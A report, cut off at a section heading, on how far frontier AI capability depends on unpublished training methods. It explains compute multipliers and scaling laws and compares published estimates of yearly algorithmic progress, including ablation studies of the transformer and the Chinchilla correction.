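# How Much Frontier AI Capability Rests on Unpublished Algorithmic Insights

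## What the question means and how the worth of an insight is measured

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer has computers adjust the parameters until the model performs well. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) attributes progress in AI to three factors: algorithmic innovation, data, and the computing power available for training. The companies with the strongest models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now keep most of their training methods secret. Secrecy can preserve their lead if it depends mainly on those methods, but protects it much less if it depends mainly on the size of their computing clusters, because anyone who can buy enough chips can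 then follow.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP.

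Pretraining, the first stage, teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats this stage as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. The usual score is pretraining loss, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". When the model is given the first three words, its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3. Pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens of a test text, and lower is better.

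Post-training follows pretraining and shapes what the model can do with what it has learned. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so a secret about reinforcement learning, however valuable, does not change the pretraining loss curve.

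Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and researchers call the formulas that describe the fall scaling laws. A widely used one comes from a 2022 paper known by the name of its model, Chinchilla. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, build on it:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and researchers fit the other constants to data. A lab can use such a formula to train a series of small models, draw the curve, and estimate what a much larger run would achieve with the same methods. It can also compare two methods by comparing their curves.

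### The compute multiplier

A method's compute multiplier is how many times as much compute a lab would need to reach the same loss without it. A method that reaches the old loss with a third of the compute has a multiplier of three. The academic literature mostly calls this "compute-equivalent gain". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase "compute multiplier" in interviews in 2023, and the blog post *Compute Multipliers* (2023) takes the term from those interviews.

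Anson Ho's guide for the research group Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), presents the idea as a picture. Put training compute on the horizontal axis, with each step a multiplication, and capability on the vertical axis. A given set of methods traces a rising line, and a better method shifts the whole line to the left. Read across, the shift means the same capability for less compute. Read upwards, it means more capability for the same compute, as if the lab's budget had grown. Hence the definition:

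effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

A lab can calculate its own multiplier directly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the procedure with invented numbers. In 2025 the lab trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP and knows the scaling curve of its 2025 methods. In 2026 it uses new methods to train a better model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It then uses the old curve to find how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the new model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the multiplier is a little over three. Outsiders can rarely do this because they have neither the old curve nor the compute figures.

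*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a cruder procedure for post-training methods. Researchers find a smaller model with the method that beats a larger, otherwise similar model without it on a test. If the larger model took ten times the training compute, the method is worth at least a tenfold increase in training compute on that test.

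The new line may be steeper than the old one, not just shifted sideways, in which case the multiplier grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the multiplier as a function, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In Davidson's made-up example, mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) has a multiplier of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A multiplier is incomplete without the scale at which it applies and the method it improves on.

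Multiplying the gains from each of a lab's secrets doesn't give their combined worth, because improvements overlap and some of them fix the same weakness. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of well-known improvements in small models, they measured a joint gain of 7.9 times over an older type of network, while the product of the individual gains would have been 21.7.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits the definition even less well. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capability for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual accounting, which leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, would make that a multiplier of thirty or more. Distillation does not by itself take a lab beyond the best model it can already learn from, so a large multiplier of this kind helps a follower much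 more than a leader.

### What a lab can keep to itself

Labs guard other information besides their methods. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures took some thought because they give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. Anthropic was similarly cautious when the evaluation group METR studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

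Four kinds of private knowledge matter to capability: algorithms, data, engineering know-how, and knowledge of what failed. In this report, an algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that gets more capability from the same training compute. Algorithms in the narrow sense clearly qualify, whether they concern the network's structure, the rule for updating its parameters, or the design of the reinforcement learning.

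Data counts partly as algorithmic insight. Knowing how to filter web text, how to write useful synthetic examples, or how much code to put in the training mix (Raschka's example) is knowledge of a method, and it raises the multiplier. The dataset itself is an asset, more like a computing cluster than an idea. A rival who learned the method would still have to pay for the data, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

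Engineering know-how mostly falls outside the definition, though a lab may depend on it. FlashAttention, a published way of organising a network's calculations, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so its compute multiplier is one. Techniques for splitting a training run across many chips make large runs feasible but also barely affect the measure. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that a big cluster does not guarantee a powerful model, because using it is a hard engineering problem that takes talented people. This is a gap in the measure, because a secret that determines whether a run of 10^26 FLOP finishes at all could matter more than a threefold multiplier, yet it would show up, if anywhere, as more training compute.

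Unlike the other kinds of knowledge, knowing what failed doesn't improve any training run directly. It saves research compute, the computing power that a lab spends on experiments. Progress comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work, as Tadepalli (2026) puts it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, and each trial uses researchers' time and chips. Some failures appear only in large trials. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A list of dead ends is therefore worth money to a rival, but this report treats it as a way to reach insights with fewer experiments, not as an insight itself.

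These distinctions are hard to measure. Statistical studies observe a model's training compute, release date and test scores, and group the effects of everything else into a remainder. Ho and colleagues state that their method cannot separate better data from better use of data. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, could not correct for differences in training data, partly because developers often do not disclose them. "Algorithmic progress", the usual name for the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, also covers both data and algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the term for algorithms, data quality and training techniques.

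The study that addresses secrecy most directly has the same difficulty. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates a company effect, the part of performance associated with a model's developer after accounting for training compute and release date. It groups fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models for distillation and engineering excellence under this effect. A large company effect would therefore show that a developer has something its rivals lack, but not that this is an idea a departing employee could take elsewhere.

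### Three meanings of "how much"

People who argue about how much rests on secrets are often answering different questions. Some are asking about the level of capability, meaning what share of the difference between a frontier model and some primitive starting point comes from unpublished methods. Others are asking about growth, such as what share of the past two years' improvement those methods explain. A third question concerns a lab's lead over its rivals at a given moment.

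A method that everyone knows can contribute a lot to the level and the growth but nothing to the lead. The Chinchilla scaling law, for example, corrected the earlier advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the frontier models of their time. But the paper is public and any competent developer can apply it, so two developers who both do so gain no lead over each other from it.

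Fast algorithmic progress is not evidence that labs hold valuable secrets. If every improvement were published on the day it was discovered, the yearly rate of progress could be very high while labs had no private advantage. Conversely, in a slow year, one modest unpublished trick might account for a lab's whole lead.

### Two labs compared

Suppose two labs use the same methods, except that lab A also has a secret method with a multiplier of three. Lab A trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and lab B trains one with 10^25. Lab A's effective compute is then 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 30 times lab B's. The larger cluster accounts for a factor of 10 and the secret for a factor of three.

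Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they let us divide a product into shares. The base-10 logarithm of 30 is 1.48, of which compute contributes 1.00 and the secret 0.48. Compute therefore accounts for about 68% of the gap and the secret for about 32%.

With ordinary subtraction, the share credited to the secret depends on the order in which the advantages are added. If lab B's effective compute is 1 and lab A's is 30, there are 29 units to explain. Adding the bigger cluster first takes B from 1 to 10, and the secret then takes it from 10 to 30, so the secret accounts for 20 of the 29 units, or 69%. Adding the secret first takes B only from 1 to 3, so the secret accounts for 2 units, or 7%. On the logarithmic scale the order makes no difference. Ho and colleagues use this scale when they attribute about 20% of nine years of algorithmic gains to the transformer, the network design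 behind nearly all current language models. They divide the logarithm of the transformer's sevenfold multiplier by the logarithm of a total gain of about 20,000-fold.

Another reason is how capability responds to compute. Over a wide range, multiplying compute by a given factor raises capability by roughly the same amount each time, provided capability is measured on a sensible scale. Raw test scores are unsuitable because they bunch up near 100%. Mertens and colleagues therefore use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and estimate that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At that rate, lab A's thirtyfold lead adds 1.17. If lab B scores 50%, lab A should score about 76%; if lab B scores 90%, lab A should score about 97%. The lead adds 26 points in the first case and 7 in the second, but the secret's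 share of it in log-odds is 32% in both.

The example also shows how much the three meanings can differ. Suppose both labs use published methods that give a tenfold gain over an old recipe, and a factor of four of that gain came in the past two years. Two years ago, lab A trained with 10^25 FLOP and had no secret. For the level, the starting point is the old recipe with 10^22 FLOP.

| What lab A's model is compared with | Gap in effective compute | Share from training compute | Share from published methods | Share from the secret |
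|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old recipe with 10^22 FLOP (level) | 300,000× | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Lab A's own model of two years ago (growth) | 120× | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| Lab B's model today (lead) | 30× | 68% | 0% | 32% |

The same unpublished insight, with the same multiplier, accounts for 9%, 23% or 32%, depending on the comparison. The 9% figure is also partly arbitrary, because a lower starting point would make it even smaller.

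Withholding an insight affects a lab's lead, and the multiplier is a better measure of that effect than the share. If lab B bought a cluster as large as lab A's, the secret would account for 100% of the remaining gap, but the gap would be only threefold, and lab B could close it by tripling its compute again. The claim that a lab's secrets outweigh a much larger cluster therefore means that the multiplier exceeds the ratio between the clusters. Lab A's secret would have to be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute to outweigh its advantage in chips.

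The worth of an insight also depends on who the rival is. If three leading labs have each found the same unpublished method, it gives none of them a lead over the other two, but all three keep an advantage over a university or start-up that has not found it.

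## How fast training methods improve each year

How long a secret method stays valuable depends partly on how fast everyone else's methods improve. A compute multiplier of three would be a long lead if other methods improved by 10% a year, but a short one if they improved tenfold. Published estimates of the yearly rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range from 3× to 60×. At 3×, the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls to a third each year.

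Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so researchers estimate it as the improvement in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth as the part of economic growth not explained by growth in inputs. AI researchers mostly use one of two procedures.

### Tracking the least compute that reaches a given level

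Anson Ho's guide for Epoch AI calls the simpler procedure "lines on a graph". An analyst picks a capability level, such as a score of 30 on some test, and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The analyst plots all these models by date and the logarithm of their training compute, and fits a straight line. If the base-10 logarithm falls by one per year, the compute needed for that score is falling tenfold a year. The analyst then repeats this for other scores and combines the slopes.

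Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell for models released from 2023 to 2025. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He drew a trend line for every fifth point on the index. The median slope was 16× a year, which halves the compute needed every 2.9 months. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57×, which he rounds to 60×, or a halving every 2 months. His overall estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

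Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher checked one pair of models by hand, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found a pace of roughly 40× a year. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute. However, it also produced far longer answers, and the extra compute needed to generate them offset some of the saving in training.

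Each line in Scher's analysis has at most eight models, so a single unusual one can badly skew the slope. At an index score of 45, the slope is 30,000× a year. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. This difference makes the slope steeper, but it can't reflect a tenfold improvement in training efficiency within a week.

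A critic of the analysis argued that its headline result came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers are reputed to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. When a later model matches one of them with much less compute, the reduction reflects the first developer's inefficiency as well as progress across the field. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic conceded that the two models were not driving the result, but still thought the change was significant for removing two data points.

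I think the rerun settles the narrow dispute in Scher's favour, at least for the median.

The critic is still right that catching up with Grok or Llama differs from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and that an average of the two doesn't accurately describe either. The 16× figure may also be too high for other reasons. Developers of later models have had more time to tune them to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use extra compute to work through a problem at length before answering, and the training figures don't include it.

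Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had tried nearly the same procedure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to check their main result. Their median was 10× a year, with individual lines from 2× to 400×, and they considered the method quite unreliable. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that one-month difference to a full year would give an implausible rate of 5 to the twelfth power, or about 244 million× a year.

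### Fitting a model of capability, compute and date

The other procedure uses all the models at once. Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced its parameter count N and token count D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

L = E + a/N_eff^α + b/D_eff^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. In the formulas, a year of better methods has the same effect as enlarging the network and training it on more text, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of this effective size and effective amount of text. A computer fits the constants to the losses of real models. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(α′ + β′) years.

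In the 2024 study, the researchers used the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia text and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× reduction each year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. When they pooled the ten best-predicting versions of the formula, out of about 90 they compared, the interval for the halving time widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's guide, which uses updated data, gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year for the study.

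The main difficulty is that methods and compute improved together. If nearly every later model is also bigger, a formula in which compute drives most of the progress fits the data about as well as one in which methods do. Extending the trend over long periods is also risky. It implies a gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain even half that large in their data.

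The 3× figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining and its data end in 2023, before reasoning models. It is still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, gives a range of 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* was partly an attempt to separate methods from compute more cleanly. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score near the top, so Ho, Denain and colleagues first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

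score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b a number for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On the resulting scale the original GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The researchers then related capability to training compute F:

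C_m = k log F_m + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within a single family. These models share a training recipe, so differences in method could not distort the estimate. With k fixed, b was calculated for every model, and its rate of increase was measured among the most capable ones. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Because b rose by 0.297 a year, the yearly saving in compute is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

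Only three model families had enough data, all of them Meta's, with four models each. The estimates are 5× and 4× a year for the first two Llama generations and 20× for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 has a much lower k, meaning that compute adds less capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. The researchers did not know why Llama 3.1 differed. The intervals across the three families run from 1× to 50×, though Epoch AI's guide lists them as 2× to 50×. The central estimate also depends on the statistical method. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7×, which is probably too low because k then includes some of the improvement in methods. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20×, with an interval from 7× to 40×.

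Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced benchmark scores with METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Their calculation is a subtraction:

g_A = g_Y/γ − g_C

The terms g_A, g_Y and g_C are the yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, of the compute multiplier, the time horizon and training compute. The exponent γ, which has been estimated at about 0.45, is how strongly the horizon responds to compute when methods stay the same. Some round numbers illustrate the equation. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, a growth rate of 1.19. Dividing by 0.45 gives 2.6, the growth rate of effective compute needed to produce that trend. Training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year, a rate of about 1.5. The remaining 1.1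 corresponds to methods improving 3× a year.

Their own data give 1.265, or 3.5× a year, with an interval from 2× to 37×. Epoch AI's guide rounds these to 3× and an interval of 2× to 40×. The estimate's strengths are that it includes post-training and measures something closer to useful work. But γ comes from just two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the result is sensitive to it. In the round-number example, a γ of 0.35 would more than double the rate, to between 6× and 7×.

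### Checks from prices and from one company's models

Prices offer a check that needs no figures for training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025 and fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds(score) + β₂ × time

The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. These estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

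Prices also fall because sellers compete and chips improve. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer and which should therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware. The remaining improvement was 3.2× a year on the science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 6.8×, and 3.3× on the mathematics. These figures cover only record-setting models. With every open-weight model included, the science rate drops to 0.85×, which is no measurable progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for something other than the price of these benchmarks.

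*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the agreement between 3.2× and the 2024 pretraining figure as a reason to pool them. The agreement is some reassurance, but the two rates measure different things. A method that fits the same capability into a smaller network reduces the compute needed to run the model, even if training takes just as much as before.

Epoch AI's guide also compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025. They used about the same training compute, but the newer one scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Judging by the scores of OpenAI's other models without reasoning training, achieving the same improvement with more pretraining compute would have taken 32× to about 3,000× as much, equivalent to a gain of 2× to 5× a year over five years. This comparison is unusual because both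 models come from a leading lab, so OpenAI's unpublished insights could have contributed to the result. However, gpt-oss-20b is a small model that may have learned from larger ones, and it reasons before it answers.

| Estimate | Models and period | Measure of capability | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
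| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models, 2023–2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's models, 2019–2025 | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Scher, for MIRI | Record-setters, 2023–2025 | Ten benchmarks averaged | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80%, around his overall estimate of 20×) |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Open-weight models, 2024–2025 | Price of a given science score | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |

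In February 2026 Anson Ho, first author of the first two studies in the table, gave a best guess that training methods improve 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. His estimate is higher than most of the formal ones partly because it is meant to cover all training, including post-training, where progress has been hard to measure because public compute figures are lacking. He describes the evidence as shoddy and says his numbers might change from one day to the next. Still, improvement of several times a year seems fairly safe to assume, because quite different estimation methods all allow for it. None of the datasets runs past 2025, so they can't rule out a change of pace since then.

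Training compute for frontier language models has meanwhile grown about 5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). On a logarithmic scale, methods would account for 41% of the yearly growth in effective compute if they improved 3× a year, and 59% if they improved 10×. Ho's full interval gives a range of 30% to 71%. It is therefore unclear whether better methods or bigger clusters contribute more to growth, even without considering which methods are secret.

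### If some labs have better methods than others

The formula in the 2024 study assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this rules out, for example, Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI. He adds a term, ε, for how far a lab's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that year. This term is probably correlated with scale, because labs decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Such a correlation could bias the study's estimate of algorithmic progress, though random differences between labs would not.

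The direction of the error depends on the sign of that correlation. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the fitted formula attributes some of the methods' effect to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. If a lab with excellent methods can win with a modest dataset while a weaker rival compensates with a massive one, as xAI is supposed to have done with Grok 3, the formula understates the effect of scale, and the estimate of progress comes out too high.

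Whitfill tested the size of the effect in a simulation that used the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between scale and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed labs differ, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

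Whitfill also offers rough evidence that the 2024 study's rate of progress is too high. In controlled experiments, where methods stay the same, the exponent for the effect of data on loss is about 0.37, while the study's estimate was about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the study's rate could be about nine times too high. Correcting the whole rate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce annual progress from 2.7× to about 1.1×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Anson Ho nevertheless calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper.

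A correction that large is hard to reconcile with the comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which doesn't depend on the exponent. The objection weakens the Rosetta Stone estimate less, because its k comes from model families with a common recipe, but the estimate therefore relies on three generations of Llama. Mertens and colleagues instead estimate a separate effect for each company.

### Secret and published progress in the same rate

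All these rates combine published and secret improvements, so even a rate of 10× a year doesn't show how much of the progress came from the secret ones.

These datasets are also limited to models whose training compute is known or can be estimated. Most models with known compute are open, and the companies that keep the most secret seldom publish the figure. For instance, Scher had no usable estimate for OpenAI's o1, which would have reached Grok 3's level first and may well have used less compute. The slopes used to convert capability into compute also come from two open-weight model families, Llama and Qwen.

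A method that a closed lab keeps to itself may not show up in the yearly rate until the developer of an open-weight model discovers it, hears about it or gains some of its benefit through distillation. It then counts as progress in that year, although the closed lab may have been using it for some time. A steady private advantage would not show up in the yearly rate either. If open developers' methods improve 10× a year and a closed lab's methods improve equally fast from a starting point five times better, the yearly rates are identical even though the closed lab stays five times ahead.

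## What the yearly improvement is made of

A yearly rate of improvement combines the effects of new network designs, cleaner datasets and many small adjustments, some of which a lab can hide more easily than others. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt older methods and trained networks with and without the newer ones to find out where the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' trend came from.

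### Small adjustments

Gundlach and colleagues first used ablation. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component for its older counterpart, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. At that size, a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made less than 5% difference. The largest gains came from moving a step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range (1.87×) and from Adam, the standard rule for updating parameters (1.67× over its predecessor).

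These gains overlapped heavily. When the researchers reversed four of the changes at once to approximate a 2017 transformer, the multiplier was 1.33×, rather than the 3.55× predicted from the separate results. They also noticed that papers introducing a method tend to report bigger gains than later papers that test it alongside others. A lab could easily have the same bias when it estimates how much its own unpublished tricks help.

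*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes similar experiments on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, gave no training gain (a multiplier of one). The 1.33× and 3.5× figures come from experiments on different methods, so they don't contradict each other, but both are tiny compared with 22,000×.

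Every method in these experiments is public. The leading labs probably have unpublished adjustments of the same kind, and the experiments don't rule out a large number of them. But if the unpublished adjustments overlap as much as the published ones do, even a large number could have a modest combined multiplier.

### Gains that grow with the training run

Before the transformer, the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and keep a running memory. A transformer can access all earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at eight sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 11 million for the LSTM, and tuned their learning rates with equal effort. The training curves covered roughly 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's multiplier was 6.3× at about 10^15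 FLOP and 26× at about 3 × 10^16.

The multiplier grows because the two designs have scaling curves of different steepness. The researchers fitted each with a power law:

L − 1.9 = a/C^b

Here L is the loss, C the training compute, and 1.9 their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The transformer has the larger exponent b. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives a multiplier that is itself a power of compute:

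f(C) = K × C^p, where p = b_transformer/b_LSTM − 1

Here C is the transformer's compute and K is a constant. The two measured multipliers imply a p of about 0.42, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.6 times larger. Extrapolating from 3 × 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of roughly 14,000×. The paper's own extrapolation, which also accounts for mixture of experts and the Chinchilla correction, is 21,400× at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

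The Chinchilla correction is the other large item. In its 2020 scaling laws paper, OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on bigger networks rather than more text. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the value of the correction without training models. They calculated how much compute a developer following the 2020 advice would waste, assuming the Chinchilla formula is right. The waste is small at the sizes OpenAI had tested but grows to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and nearly 10× at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

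On a logarithmic scale, 91% of the 21,400× gain comes from the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and the Chinchilla correction, which DeepMind published in 2022. Most of the gain the study could trace therefore came from knowledge available to any competent developer. But the study could trace only published methods, so it can't show that secret ones were unimportant.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

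The largest experiments are about five orders of magnitude below 10^23 FLOP. A later revision of the paper shows how much a small change in the fitted lines affects the extrapolation to that scale.

| Quantity | First version | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer over LSTM, at about 10^15 FLOP | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| The same, at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26× | 29× |
| LSTM to transformer, extrapolated to the compute of 2017 | 91× | 77× |
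| LSTM to transformer, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) | 725× | 352× |
| All methods together, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share of the total from the two large changes (logarithmic) | 89% | 88% |

The measured multipliers went up a little, and the extrapolated total fell by half. The revision also tests how sensitive the total is to the difference between the two exponents by making that difference 25% smaller or larger. If the lines must still match the measured gap at small scale, the total for 2023 ranges from 485× to 35,860×. Without that requirement, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×.

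The total is therefore very uncertain, but the claim that two changes dominate is much more robust. If the total were 485× and the estimates for the other methods were unchanged, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction would still account for about 84% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

A worse problem might be the LSTM's training settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. Something similar happened with SGD, Adam's predecessor. Researchers long considered it hopeless for training transformers, then found that it comes close to Adam with small batches and high momentum. Other estimates also suggest that the extrapolation may be somewhat high. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at about 60×, and Sanderson and colleagues put it at 20× to 50× at around 10^19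 FLOP.

The baseline matters as much as the slope. Suppose a developer trains ever larger transformers with mixture of experts and never changes the method. The developer's multiplier grows 63% a year against an LSTM, because larger runs benefit more from the transformer's steeper curve, but it stays at 2× against an ordinary transformer. No rival of a leading lab still uses LSTMs, so most of the historical 22,000× is irrelevant to the lead a lab could have today.

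The 2× for mixture of experts is disputed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* cited a January 2025 paper that reports multipliers of about 3× when one eighth of the network is active and 6× when one thirty-second is. These sparse networks needed three and six times as much text per active parameter to reach their best performance, so a researcher who trains a sparse and a dense network on the same amount of text will underrate the sparse one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two further papers in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). One reports a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP, and both found that the gain grows with compute.

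This disagreement matters for secrecy because, although mixture of experts is a public technique, its benefit varies several-fold with the number of experts and the amount of training text, and a lab can keep the settings that work best at 10^25 FLOP secret.

### Data against algorithms

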